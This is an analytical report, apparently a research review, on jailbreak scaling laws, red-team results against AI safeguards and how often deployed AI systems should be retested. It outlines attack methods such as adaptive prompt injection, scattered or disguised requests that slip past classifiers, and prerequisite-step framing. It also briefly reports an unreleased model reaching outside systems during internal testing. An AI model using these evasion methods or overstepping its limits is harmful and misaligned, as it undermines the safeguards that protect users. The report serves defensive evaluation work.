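In the example above, 70% of requests are unbroken after 100 tries. Multiplying by (100 / 1,000)^0.2, or 0.63, gives a prediction that 44% will be unbroken after 1,000 tries. That is a success rate of 56%, close to the exact 55%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, using three automated attacks, two models and two AI judges that decided whether each answer was harmful. On average, its predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.66 percentage points. A baseline that assumed each request's observed success rate was its true rate was off by 12.04 points, because it treated any request that failed in all 100 tries as one that would never succeed. In SABER's worst case, the true success rate was 89%, while SABER predicted 83% and the baseline predicted 67%.

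The attack that works best on the first try may not work best over many tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly changing letters and capitals succeeded less often on the first try than text from a model trained to write jailbreaks, but had a higher success rate by the 15th. The choice of judge can also affect the result more than the error in the forecast does. For random text changes on a Llama model, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 98% according to one judge and 88% according to the other.

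### When the curve turns exponential

Under the power law, some requests hold out for a very long time. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that this stops being true when an attack is strong compared with the model's safety training. They added specially constructed strings of text to the requests, and the share still unbroken after k tries then fell as

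C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk).

The exponent ν plays the same role as a in the Beta model, and μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law is left. If the attack gives every request some minimum chance of breaking, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

If every request has at least a 0.5% chance of breaking on each try, more than 99% of them should break within 1,000 tries, compared with 55% in the table. In the Harvard team's experiments, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, became exponential under attack, while the curve for a stronger GPT model still followed the power law.

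*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both laws. In tests on small open models, the exponent of the supposed power law kept rising, from 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli argues that the curve turns exponential because the number of test requests is limited. Once testers have broken nearly every request on the list, the curve describes only the hardest one, and the chance that a single request survives always falls exponentially. The turn came later when the list was longer, as this explanation predicts.

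In Biroli's alternative, the resistance of requests roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. When it was fitted to 100 tries on each of two models, its predictions of the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000 tries were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The law used in SABER was off by a factor of about 1.7 for one model and 2 for the other.

This does not settle the dispute, because Biroli mostly attacked models by adding random noise. The strings used by Halder and colleagues are stronger and may leave no request safe. But a stronger attack also exhausts a short list of requests sooner, so Biroli's explanation would also produce an early turn to an exponential curve. Running the strong attack on a much longer list would help distinguish the two explanations. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures the attacker's computing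 effort instead of tries and proposes a third shape, an exponential curve that levels off.

In Biroli's study, people who did not know the AI judges' verdicts also checked answers. For one model, they considered only 14% of the answers flagged by one judge to be harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the other. A forecast of a judge's verdicts can therefore be accurate and still greatly overstate how much harmful material an attacker would get.

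### Learning from attacks that failed

AI testers can learn something even from attempts that never produce a harmful answer. A prompt that a model refuses every time in testing may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured such chances and used them to forecast failures in larger sets of prompts. Testers with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate the chance of a specific harmful answer without waiting for it to appear.

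The method converts each prompt's chance of success, p, into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Testers plot the ten highest scores, each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The statistics of extreme events, such as floods, suggest that these points will often lie close to a straight line. Testers then extend the line to estimate the worst prompt's chance of success in a much larger set.

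Jones and colleagues tried this on AI-written prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all the settings in which they forecast the most dangerous prompt, they came that close 72% of the time, but the misses were so large that the average error was a factor of about 50. Their forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

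They also ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled many answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Their predictions of whether any prompt would work more than half the time were correct in 75% of cases. This kind of sampling requires many answers when harmful ones are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number needed by steering the model towards harmful answers and correcting the estimate for the steering.

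The forecasts assume that later prompts will resemble the test prompts and that attackers won't adapt, so they predict accidents in ordinary use better than the success of a determined attacker. They also cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, whereas widely used models handle billions of queries a day.

### What a quiet month means

A quiet month can mean that no attacks succeeded or that no new techniques appeared. If testers make 1,000 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 successes in a million attempts.

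Finding no new technique among the successful attacks means more when more attacks succeeded. If each success had a 4.8% chance of using a new technique, as estimated earlier, a month with 20 successes would still bring no new technique 37% of the time. Testers would need 61 successes in a row without a new technique to be 95% confident that the chance had fallen below 4.8%.

Both calculations apply only to attackers like the ones who took part. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports on more than 500 pairings of an attacking model with a target model. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A company that keeps the same automated attacker while its product improves may therefore go months with few successful attacks because the attacker is now too weak, even if a newer one would succeed.

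Near misses can show that risk is rising before a deployed model gives a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest chance of a harmful answer among the prompts the model receives. If that figure rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model is closer to failing.

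## Do better safeguards and new models make earlier testing out of date?

There is good evidence that some AI systems have become much harder to break, but also that a reassuring test result can expire quickly.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years attacking models from most of the leading companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak that made the earlier system answer requests about biological misuse. For the later one, they needed over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long.

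Part of the gap exists because the experts used an already public jailbreak on the older system but had to devise their own for the newer one. The 10 minutes don't include the time someone else spent inventing the public jailbreak. The comparison is still fair, because a real attacker can look up public jailbreaks too.

The two figures come from different products, so they don't show that testers ran out of flaws to find in either one as testing continued. AISI attributes the difference to extra layers of protection, such as classifiers, and to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

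AISI still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the gains were uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, reported that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Progress was slowest for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Attackers can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals, and the developer cannot patch copies on other people's computers.

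More intelligent models were not much safer. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from the 2025 agent challenge, and the scores explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance.

AISI's blog listed no second edition of the report by late November 2026, but FAR.AI published comparable figures that July. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a toolkit that combines known jailbreak components into new attacks. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

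According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attacker could find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 for $58, or $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. That figure is a statistical lower bound that depends on how much FAR.AI tested, so a longer search that also found nothing would have raised it. The estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and for some models expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

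### Four versions of one filter

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of a safeguard that improved under repeated attack. The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, is a set of filters trained on example conversations, which Claude generates from Anthropic's list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two large tests by outsiders.

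In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version. In automated tests, 4.4% of jailbreak prompts got past this version, compared with 86% for the model alone. It increased computing costs by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this change was not statistically significant.

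The second test was a public demonstration in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, it would have looked as successful as the prototype test. Anthropic had announced cash prizes on the third day, so the late successes may be partly due to the money as well as practice.

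The demonstration was easier to attack than a live product in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic left the filter unchanged all week. In a live product, Anthropic could have investigated users who kept triggering the filter and updated it to counter their methods.

Further testing showed that the design was weak because one classifier read the user's message and another read the model's answer, but neither read both. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a request through harmless-looking material, or got the model to answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the question. These attacks can also make the model less useful. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult multiple-choice science test from 74% to 49% in one case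 and 32% in the other, when guessing would score about 25%.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This required more computing, so later versions first run a check that needs less, and send only suspicious conversations to the main classifier. In the version for live products, the first check is a probe, a simple formula that scores the numbers the model computes internally as it writes.

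Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked all four versions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Share of live requests refused | Added computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
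| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Live product | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The live version has the lowest rate of high-risk jailbreaks, but that rate is based on only one jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for improvement is stronger if we combine the three newer versions, which had 8 high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts. The original rate would have produced about 19. This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic changed the questions and the payments when it tested the two-stage version.

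Participants found four jailbreaks that got the original design to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one on the exchange classifier, which took 100 hours, and none on the last two versions. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Anyone who looked only at the programme's 569,000 attempts would have concluded that the two-stage version had withstood universal jailbreaks.

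The live version's record of 1,736 hours without a universal jailbreak is also weak evidence of its robustness. The 2025 demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. At that rate, a filter would have about a 63% chance of going 1,736 hours without one.

The savings are easier to confirm. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the live version adds about 1% to the computing required and that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The table shows a smaller drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, because its baseline is Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the original design, which refused far fewer requests than the 2025 system.

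A company can also make jailbreaks rarer by refusing more requests. Fable 5, for example, launched with a very broad biology filter. Anthropic reports that the August 2026 update cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as the older Opus 4.8, because the classifiers sent flagged work to Opus 4.8. A test result therefore means little without the refusal rate at the time of the test.

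### Defences that had only faced old attacks

Developers often test a new defence with a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero.

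In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes several prompts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best to write the next batch. People do this by trial and error, but Nasr and colleagues also automated it in three ways. They trained a language model on feedback from its own attempts, generated variations of promising prompts, and used the target model's internal calculations to work out which words to change.

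Two of the defences try to keep an agent's attention on the user's task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special symbols, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, a standard set of old prompt injections succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. More than 500 participants in an online contest found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting and 178 on prompt sandwiching.

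One successful injection presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't stop this attack, because the agent treats the harmful action as part of carrying out that request.

The original tests of these defences were inadequate from the start, because they used a list of known attacks and left out any that an attacker would invent after studying the defence. The defences themselves had not weakened over time.

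The results are compatible with AISI's 40-fold improvement. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether anyone could break each defence, and did not try to measure how hard it was. They also tested each defence separately, while companies such as Anthropic combine several. A defence that a determined attacker can always break may still be useful if it takes much longer to break, though the improvement AISI measured was from ten minutes to roughly one working day.

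### Stronger attackers and unchanged systems

Attackers can also improve while the system stays the same. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, using more than 600 pairings of an attacking model and a target. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so the models would agree to attack. The attackers then had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

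The researchers measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. For most targets, success depended on the gap between the two scores and followed an S-shaped curve:

logit(success rate) = α + β × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and α and β are constants estimated separately for each target.

To illustrate the curve with invented constants, suppose a target scores 70% on the exam, α is 0 and β is 1.5.

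| Attacker's exam score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 22% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |

An owner who had tested the target only with the weakest attacker would still believe that 22% of attacks succeeded, when 79% of attacks using the strongest model did. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that each new model increases the risk to systems already in use. The same curve predicts that human attackers, whose ability is roughly fixed, will become less effective as targets improve.

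Safety training also affects how well a model resists attacks. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted, and the researchers excluded them when fitting the overall trend for target models. Later Llama models did not have this advantage, so a company's newer models are not always harder to attack.

AISI's finding that capability hardly predicts resistance seems to conflict with this curve. The results may differ because AISI's attackers were human contestants, and on an S-shaped curve the target's capability makes little difference while the attacker is far more capable. The models AISI compared also came from companies that put very different amounts of effort into safety, which would obscure any trend.

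Attack tools have improved along with the models used to carry out attacks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies had already said that AISI's attackers developed more sophisticated methods each time defenders made progress.

### What to rerun after a change

The results that need checking depend on what changed and on whether each attack originally worked.

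| What changed | Attacks that used to work | Attacks that used to fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company added a filter or other block | Rerun, with new wordings | Usually still fail; check a sample |
| The company retrained the model or loosened a filter | Rerun | Rerun |
| The company replaced the model | Rerun | Rerun |
| The agent gained a tool | Usually still work | Rerun on every route that involves the tool |
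| Attackers improved | Still work | Search again with the stronger attacker |

An added filter rarely lets through something the system already blocked, so most results for attacks that failed remain valid. Attacks that succeeded need more attention, because a repair may stop the reported prompt but miss a reworded one. For Fable 5, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the June repair, which is the right comparison, provided the second round includes new attacks.

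Loosening a filter has the opposite effect. An attack that got past Fable 5's strict biology filter would probably still work after the August update loosened it, and attacks that the strict filter stopped might now succeed. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no figures for new attacks.

#### When the model is replaced

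Replacing the model can undo a repair. If the repair was extra training, the company has to repeat that training on the new model. A separate filter can stay in place but may no longer be adequate. In AISI's example, a new model can process a language or code that its weaker filter can't, so an attacker can communicate with the model without the filter detecting anything harmful. Anthropic's probe reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so a new model needs a new probe.

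Old attacks often work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each newer model. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) followed one attack for a few months. It tested the attack on leading models in May 2026, reported it to developers and later tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it was much weaker but still partly worked.

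Other comparisons found setbacks. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) replayed old attacks on later versions of Google's Gemma models and found that safety did not improve steadily. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues in which updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently make the models more resistant to attacks.

Even a minor update can make a model less resistant to attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran matched automated attacks on three models. Fable 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1, released less than three months later, lost most of that gain. Each model was also weakest against different kinds of harmful request, so testers who concentrated on Fable 5's weak points could have missed Fable 5.1's. The study recommends assessing each version and each category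 of harm separately.

These setbacks don't prove that repaired flaws came back. A flaw returns only if an attack works on one version, fails on the next because of a repair, and works again later. If an attack works on every version, the company never removed the flaw. *REPRO* (2026) seems to describe flaws that were never removed, since attacks on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, although the paper did not measure how often. Average resistance could also fall because of new flaws.

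There is therefore little public evidence on whether repaired flaws return. The Gemma study's method, which replays saved attacks across four model generations, could detect flaws that do. Companies could use the same method with their own records of repaired flaws, and they would know which repairs they had made and when. Until such data exist, it is safest to assume that any repair may disappear when the model changes.

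#### New tools and settings

A new tool can expose an agent to new attacks even if the model and its filters stay the same. Suppose an agent reads text from three sources and can take four kinds of action, which gives an attacker 12 possible routes from planted text to a harmful action. If the company adds a calendar that the agent can both read and edit, there are four sources and five actions, or 20 routes. Only one of the eight new routes lies entirely within the calendar. In the other seven, text in the calendar triggers an old action or text in an old source changes the calendar, so testing the calendar by itself would miss them.

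One injection in Nasr and colleagues' study was designed to make an agent invite an outsider to a company's Slack workspace. An agent that cannot send invitations is safe from that attack until someone gives it permission to send them.

Changing a model's settings can matter just as much. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models and found that turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. If someone tested the model with reasoning on and then turned it off to save money, their results would apply to a much safer configuration than the one in use.

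#### When only the attacker improves

If the system and its settings haven't changed, an attack that worked last year should still work, so testers don't need to repeat it. Failed attacks are less reliable evidence, because they show only what attackers could do with the tools of that period. Replaying the old prompts would only repeat those failures, so the company should give the old list of forbidden requests to a newer attacker and let it look for its own methods.

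To make these choices, testers need a record of each attack that includes the model version, the filter and reasoning settings, the available tools and the attacker's budget. The record should also include failed prompts, because some may succeed against a loosened filter or a new model.

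## How often should a deployed system be tested again?

A company can retest a deployed system on fixed dates, whenever something changes, or continuously. Suppose it tests an email agent every January and July. In March it lets the agent edit users' calendars, which creates a new flaw. In May somebody publishes a better attack tool, which makes it possible to exploit a flaw the agent had from the start.

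If the company tests on fixed dates, attackers can use the calendar flaw for four months and the older flaw for two. If it tests before each change, it can catch the calendar flaw before launch. But the agent doesn't change in May, so the older flaw may remain until the next update. An automated attacker that runs continuously might find the calendar flaw within hours, but it would miss the older flaw until someone gave it the new tool.

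### The best case for each schedule

A fixed schedule prompts testing even when nobody notices a reason for it. Attackers don't announce their progress, and a company in a hurry can persuade itself that its latest change was too small to matter. Fixed dates also let the company book outside testers and set aside money. But the dates are unrelated to the risk. Testers in late June can learn little about an update released in early July, and a company that knows the date can tighten its filters for the test and loosen them afterwards.

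Testing each change before release focuses effort where new flaws are most likely and lets the company fix them before users are at risk. But someone has to decide which changes are big enough to test, and small ones add up. If each of 20 filter adjustments raises the attack success rate by 5%, none of them looks alarming, but the rate ends up at 2.7 times its original level. The company can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested fully, not just the previous one.

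Continuous testing leaves the shortest time between when a flaw appears and when it is found. It suits agents, because their tools and the content they read can change daily. But an automated attacker that keeps trying the same methods may find nothing for six months while people elsewhere invent new ones. Continuous testing also produces reports around the clock, which staff have to triage.

### A simple rule for the interval

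The best interval depends on how fast flaws arrive, how much harm they do and how good the tests are. The rule below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

Serious flaws arise at random, at an average rate of λ a month. Each costs L a month until it is discovered. The company runs a test every T months. A test costs c and finds any given flaw with probability q, and the company immediately repairs whatever the test finds.

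A new flaw waits T/2 months on average for the next test. If that test misses it, it waits another T months, and so on. The average flaw survives 1/q − 1 tests, so its average time undiscovered is

T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2).

Adding the cost of testing gives

cost per month = c/T + λLT(1/q − 1/2).

A longer interval makes the testing term smaller and the harm term larger. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

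T = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2))).

With c = $50,000, λ = 2 and L = $25,000, the best interval between tests is about 1.4 months if every test finds every flaw (q = 1), and about 0.8 months, or 25 days, if each test finds only half of them (q = 0.5). A weaker test must be repeated more often because the flaws it misses accumulate.

| Interval | Testing cost per month | Total cost per month, q = 1 | Total cost per month, q = 0.5 |
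|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $100,000 | $113,000 | $138,000 |
| 1 month | $50,000 | $75,000 | $125,000 |
| 3 months | $17,000 | $92,000 | $242,000 |
| 6 months | $8,000 | $158,000 | $458,000 |
| 12 months | $4,000 | $304,000 | $904,000 |

The company doesn't need to hit the best interval exactly, because an interval twice or half as long adds only 25% to the total cost. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of λ or L that is wrong by a factor of four also adds only 25%. With q = 0.5, however, yearly testing raises the total cost to more than seven times the minimum.

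The same model lets us compare the three schedules. Suppose the company updates the agent once a month, all new flaws arrive with the updates, and q = 0.5. If the company tests halfway between updates, the total is $125,000 a month. Moving the same test to just before each update reduces the total to $100,000, because half of the new flaws never reach users.

Continuous testing saves little unless automation also makes searching cheaper. Suppose the company spreads its spending evenly over time instead of buying separate tests, and each dollar is as likely to find a given flaw as before. At the best level of spending, the total is about $120,000 a month, compared with $122,000 for separate tests at the best interval. If automation makes each dollar of searching ten times as effective, the total falls to about $38,000.

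### Where the figures would come from

A company can find c in its own accounts. None of the contests, bounties or company reports described so far provides the other three figures for a deployed AI system. Contest logs record successful attacks, but λ measures distinct new flaws. L depends on how soon an attacker finds the flaw and how much damage results, and criminals don't publish records of either.

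It should be possible to estimate q by having two teams test the same version of a system separately. If team A finds 10 flaws, team B finds 8, and 4 are on both lists, then B found 4 of A's 10, which suggests a q of 40% for B. A found 4 of B's 8, which suggests 50% for A. Both estimates are probably too high, because the teams will tend to find the same easy flaws.

Using the average q can also make the interval too long. If q, the chance that a test finds a given flaw, is 0.9 for half of the flaws and 0.1 for the other half, the average is 0.5, but the harder-to-find flaws survive nine tests on average and cause 94% of the harm. The formula should then use the average of 1/q, which shortens the best interval from 25 days to about two weeks. If the testers' methods can never find some flaws, no interval is short enough to catch them, and the company should spend the money on different testers.

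Assuming instant repair is also too optimistic. OpenAI took about a month and a half to fix the inbox leak that Radware reported. In the example, a delay of that length would add $75,000 a month however often the company tests. The delay would not change the best interval, but it would cost more than the testing, so a company with slow repairs may gain more from speeding them up than from changing how often it tests.

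Many AI flaws can't be completely repaired. If a typical repair prevents only half of the harm, finding a flaw is worth half as much, and the best interval between tests is about 1.4 times as long. The best interval is also longer if users or outside researchers report flaws between tests, or if the company replaces the model before attackers have exploited its flaws much.

### Rare flaws that could cause a catastrophe

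The formula can give the same testing interval for a rare flaw that does enormous harm as for a common one that does a little. Suppose a kind of flaw arises only once in about four years (λ = 0.02) but costs $250 million a month. Then λL is $5 million a month, 100 times the earlier figure, so the best interval is a tenth as long. With q = 0.5, the company should run its $50,000 test every two and a half days.

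That answer deserves little trust, because nobody can estimate λ for such flaws from experience. If a company has gone two years without one, it can be 95% confident only that they arise less often than once every eight months. The formula also assumes that harm builds up evenly over time, although a single use of the flaw could do all the damage. Frequent tests give attackers less time, but they don't guarantee that the company finds the flaw first.

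For harm of this kind, a company probably gains more from a much better search before release, or from limiting what the system can do, than from repeating the same test. However, if it would have to pay for only 1% of the damage, it would minimise its own costs by waiting ten times as long between tests, or 25 days in this example.

### What the law and the companies' policies require

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to conduct and document adversarial testing, but it doesn't say how often. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for instance to public health or safety. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce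 it a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The timetable is in a voluntary code of practice. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or in some other way. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of this code calls for a framework from each company, describing how it manages risk in general, and a report on each model.

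Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out what three leading developers intend to do. The table gives the main intervals and triggers.

| Source | Fixed intervals | What triggers a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Updated report on the most capable models every 6 months, with exemptions; framework assessment every 12 months | Material changes from further training, new tools or more computing power; new uses; serious incidents and near misses; better evaluation methods |
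| Anthropic | Risk report every 3 to 6 months; outside review of procedures about once a year | Release of a significantly more capable model; discovery that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI | Decision every 6 months on whether to update the report; framework assessment every 12 months | Material changes from further training; riskier uses; serious incidents |
| Google DeepMind | Framework review every 12 months | A later version with materially greater capabilities that could undermine the earlier safety judgement |

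These are mostly deadlines for reports and reviews, and a company could meet many of them without new adversarial testing. Under the code, the six-monthly update must be based on a full risk assessment, but the company may reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it offers to the public and discuss how well the safeguards work, but the policy sets no minimum amount of new adversarial testing for each report.

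The code's strictest rule covers deliberate changes. If a change could undermine the case that a model's risks are acceptable, the company must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. This is the best form of change-triggered testing because the work is done before users are at risk.

A full assessment also takes time. The code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. In the example with q = 0.5, one evaluation would end after the next was due to begin, so a system that needs checking every month can't rely on full assessments alone. The code also asks for "lighter-touch" evaluations in between, at trigger points that companies choose. These can include the passage of time, a growing number of users or access to new tools.

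A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, an exemption that matters for old models. In the email example, attackers got a better tool in May but the agent did not change, so the company could skip the update. The code partly covers this case, because a company must also update its report when new developments undermine its earlier evaluations. But someone at the company has to notice the new tool and decide that it matters, and fixed dates are supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

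The code also has a narrow scope. It applies to models with systemic risk, and the people who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. A firm that builds an email agent on someone else's model would usually not be among them. The risks that every signatory must assess are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. A prompt injection that leaks one person's mail probably falls outside all four. The code does call for "frequent red-teaming", but in a passage about keeping intruders out of the company's networks and buildings.

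### Where the companies' policies differ

Parts of OpenAI's framework are worded more loosely than the code it is meant to satisfy. The code exempts a model that has not changed in capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, while OpenAI's exemption requires only that the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. A model given a new tool could therefore lose its exemption under the code but keep it under OpenAI's framework, unless OpenAI judged that the tool materially increased the risk. OpenAI also writes that it "may from time to time" run the lighter evaluations, which companies are expected under the code to run throughout a model's life.

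OpenAI's rules are also changing. When it published the framework in May 2026, OpenAI described an older document, the *Preparedness Framework*, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The older document focuses on the decision to release a model, and in it OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. By August, OpenAI was preparing a new version, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

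Google DeepMind sets no fixed interval for testing a model again. After each round of further training, it compares the new version's capabilities with those of the last version that had a full assessment, so that a series of small improvements doesn't escape notice. But the trigger is greater capability, and a loosened filter or a better attacker can make a model easier to misuse without making it more capable. Google DeepMind may revise its assessment of the remaining risk when it learns of incidents or other problems after release, but it doesn't commit to looking for new jailbreaks by a particular date. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes parts of the latest update but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

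Anthropic comes closest to promising never to stop testing. For models that could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, it plans to "continually" assess the threat of jailbreaks using red teaming, bounties and intelligence about attackers. It also plans to keep its filters at least as robust as the first Constitutional Classifiers. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

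For much more capable models, Anthropic plans to develop its internal red team until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. This promise is about q, unlike the others, which are about T. Anthropic could check whether it has met the promise by having both groups attack the same version and comparing the jailbreaks they find. If the internal team found more, Anthropic could test well at short notice, without waiting for outsiders to take an interest.

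American guidance treats attack exercises as part of ordinary security work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* points to the red team exercises in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. It also cites CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which regards AI red teaming as part of the wider testing and evaluation of software. On that view, a company should retest an AI system whenever it would retest other software, such as before an update. OpenAI's yearly framework assessment is meant to satisfy both California's frontier AI law and the European code.

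### Continuous testing in practice

Computer security firms already sell continuous automated red teaming, in which software keeps probing a network so that its owner doesn't have to wait for the next manual test. OpenAI's automated attacker for its Atlas agent works similarly, and OpenAI can repeat the cycle of attack and retraining as often as it wants without hiring a new team each time.

Anthropic's published tests with Shade follow a different schedule. Anthropic reported them when it released new models, so a change triggered the tests. Automation made it practical to run thousands of attempts per release, but the published results don't show how well an older model would resist the newest version of Shade several months later. Anthropic could measure this by running each new version of Shade against every model still in use. The results would show how much resistance a model loses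 as attackers improve, which can't be measured by testing only new models or reusing an old attacker.

Public contests can supply the new human ideas that an automated attacker lacks. Gray Swan announced a quarterly contest schedule in March 2026 and seems to have kept roughly to it. Anthropic's later benchmarks include new attacks, though these are only indirect evidence that each contest took place on time.

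A quarterly contest is too infrequent to be a company's only test if the invented figures above are anywhere near right. With q = 0.5, testing every three months costs about twice as much as testing at the best interval. But a company can add the new methods that contestants find to an automated attacker, which then tries them every day against each new version of the agent. Because the automated attacker covers changes to the product, contests only have to be frequent enough to keep up with new attack methods.

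### Watching for behavioural drift

Between tests, a company can monitor its system in use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends watching for behavioural drift, or changes in how a system behaves over time. For agents, this includes tracking how they interact with users, tools and other agents, as well as technical measures such as accuracy. According to the paper, many organisations track basic technical figures but miss gradual changes that affect safety.

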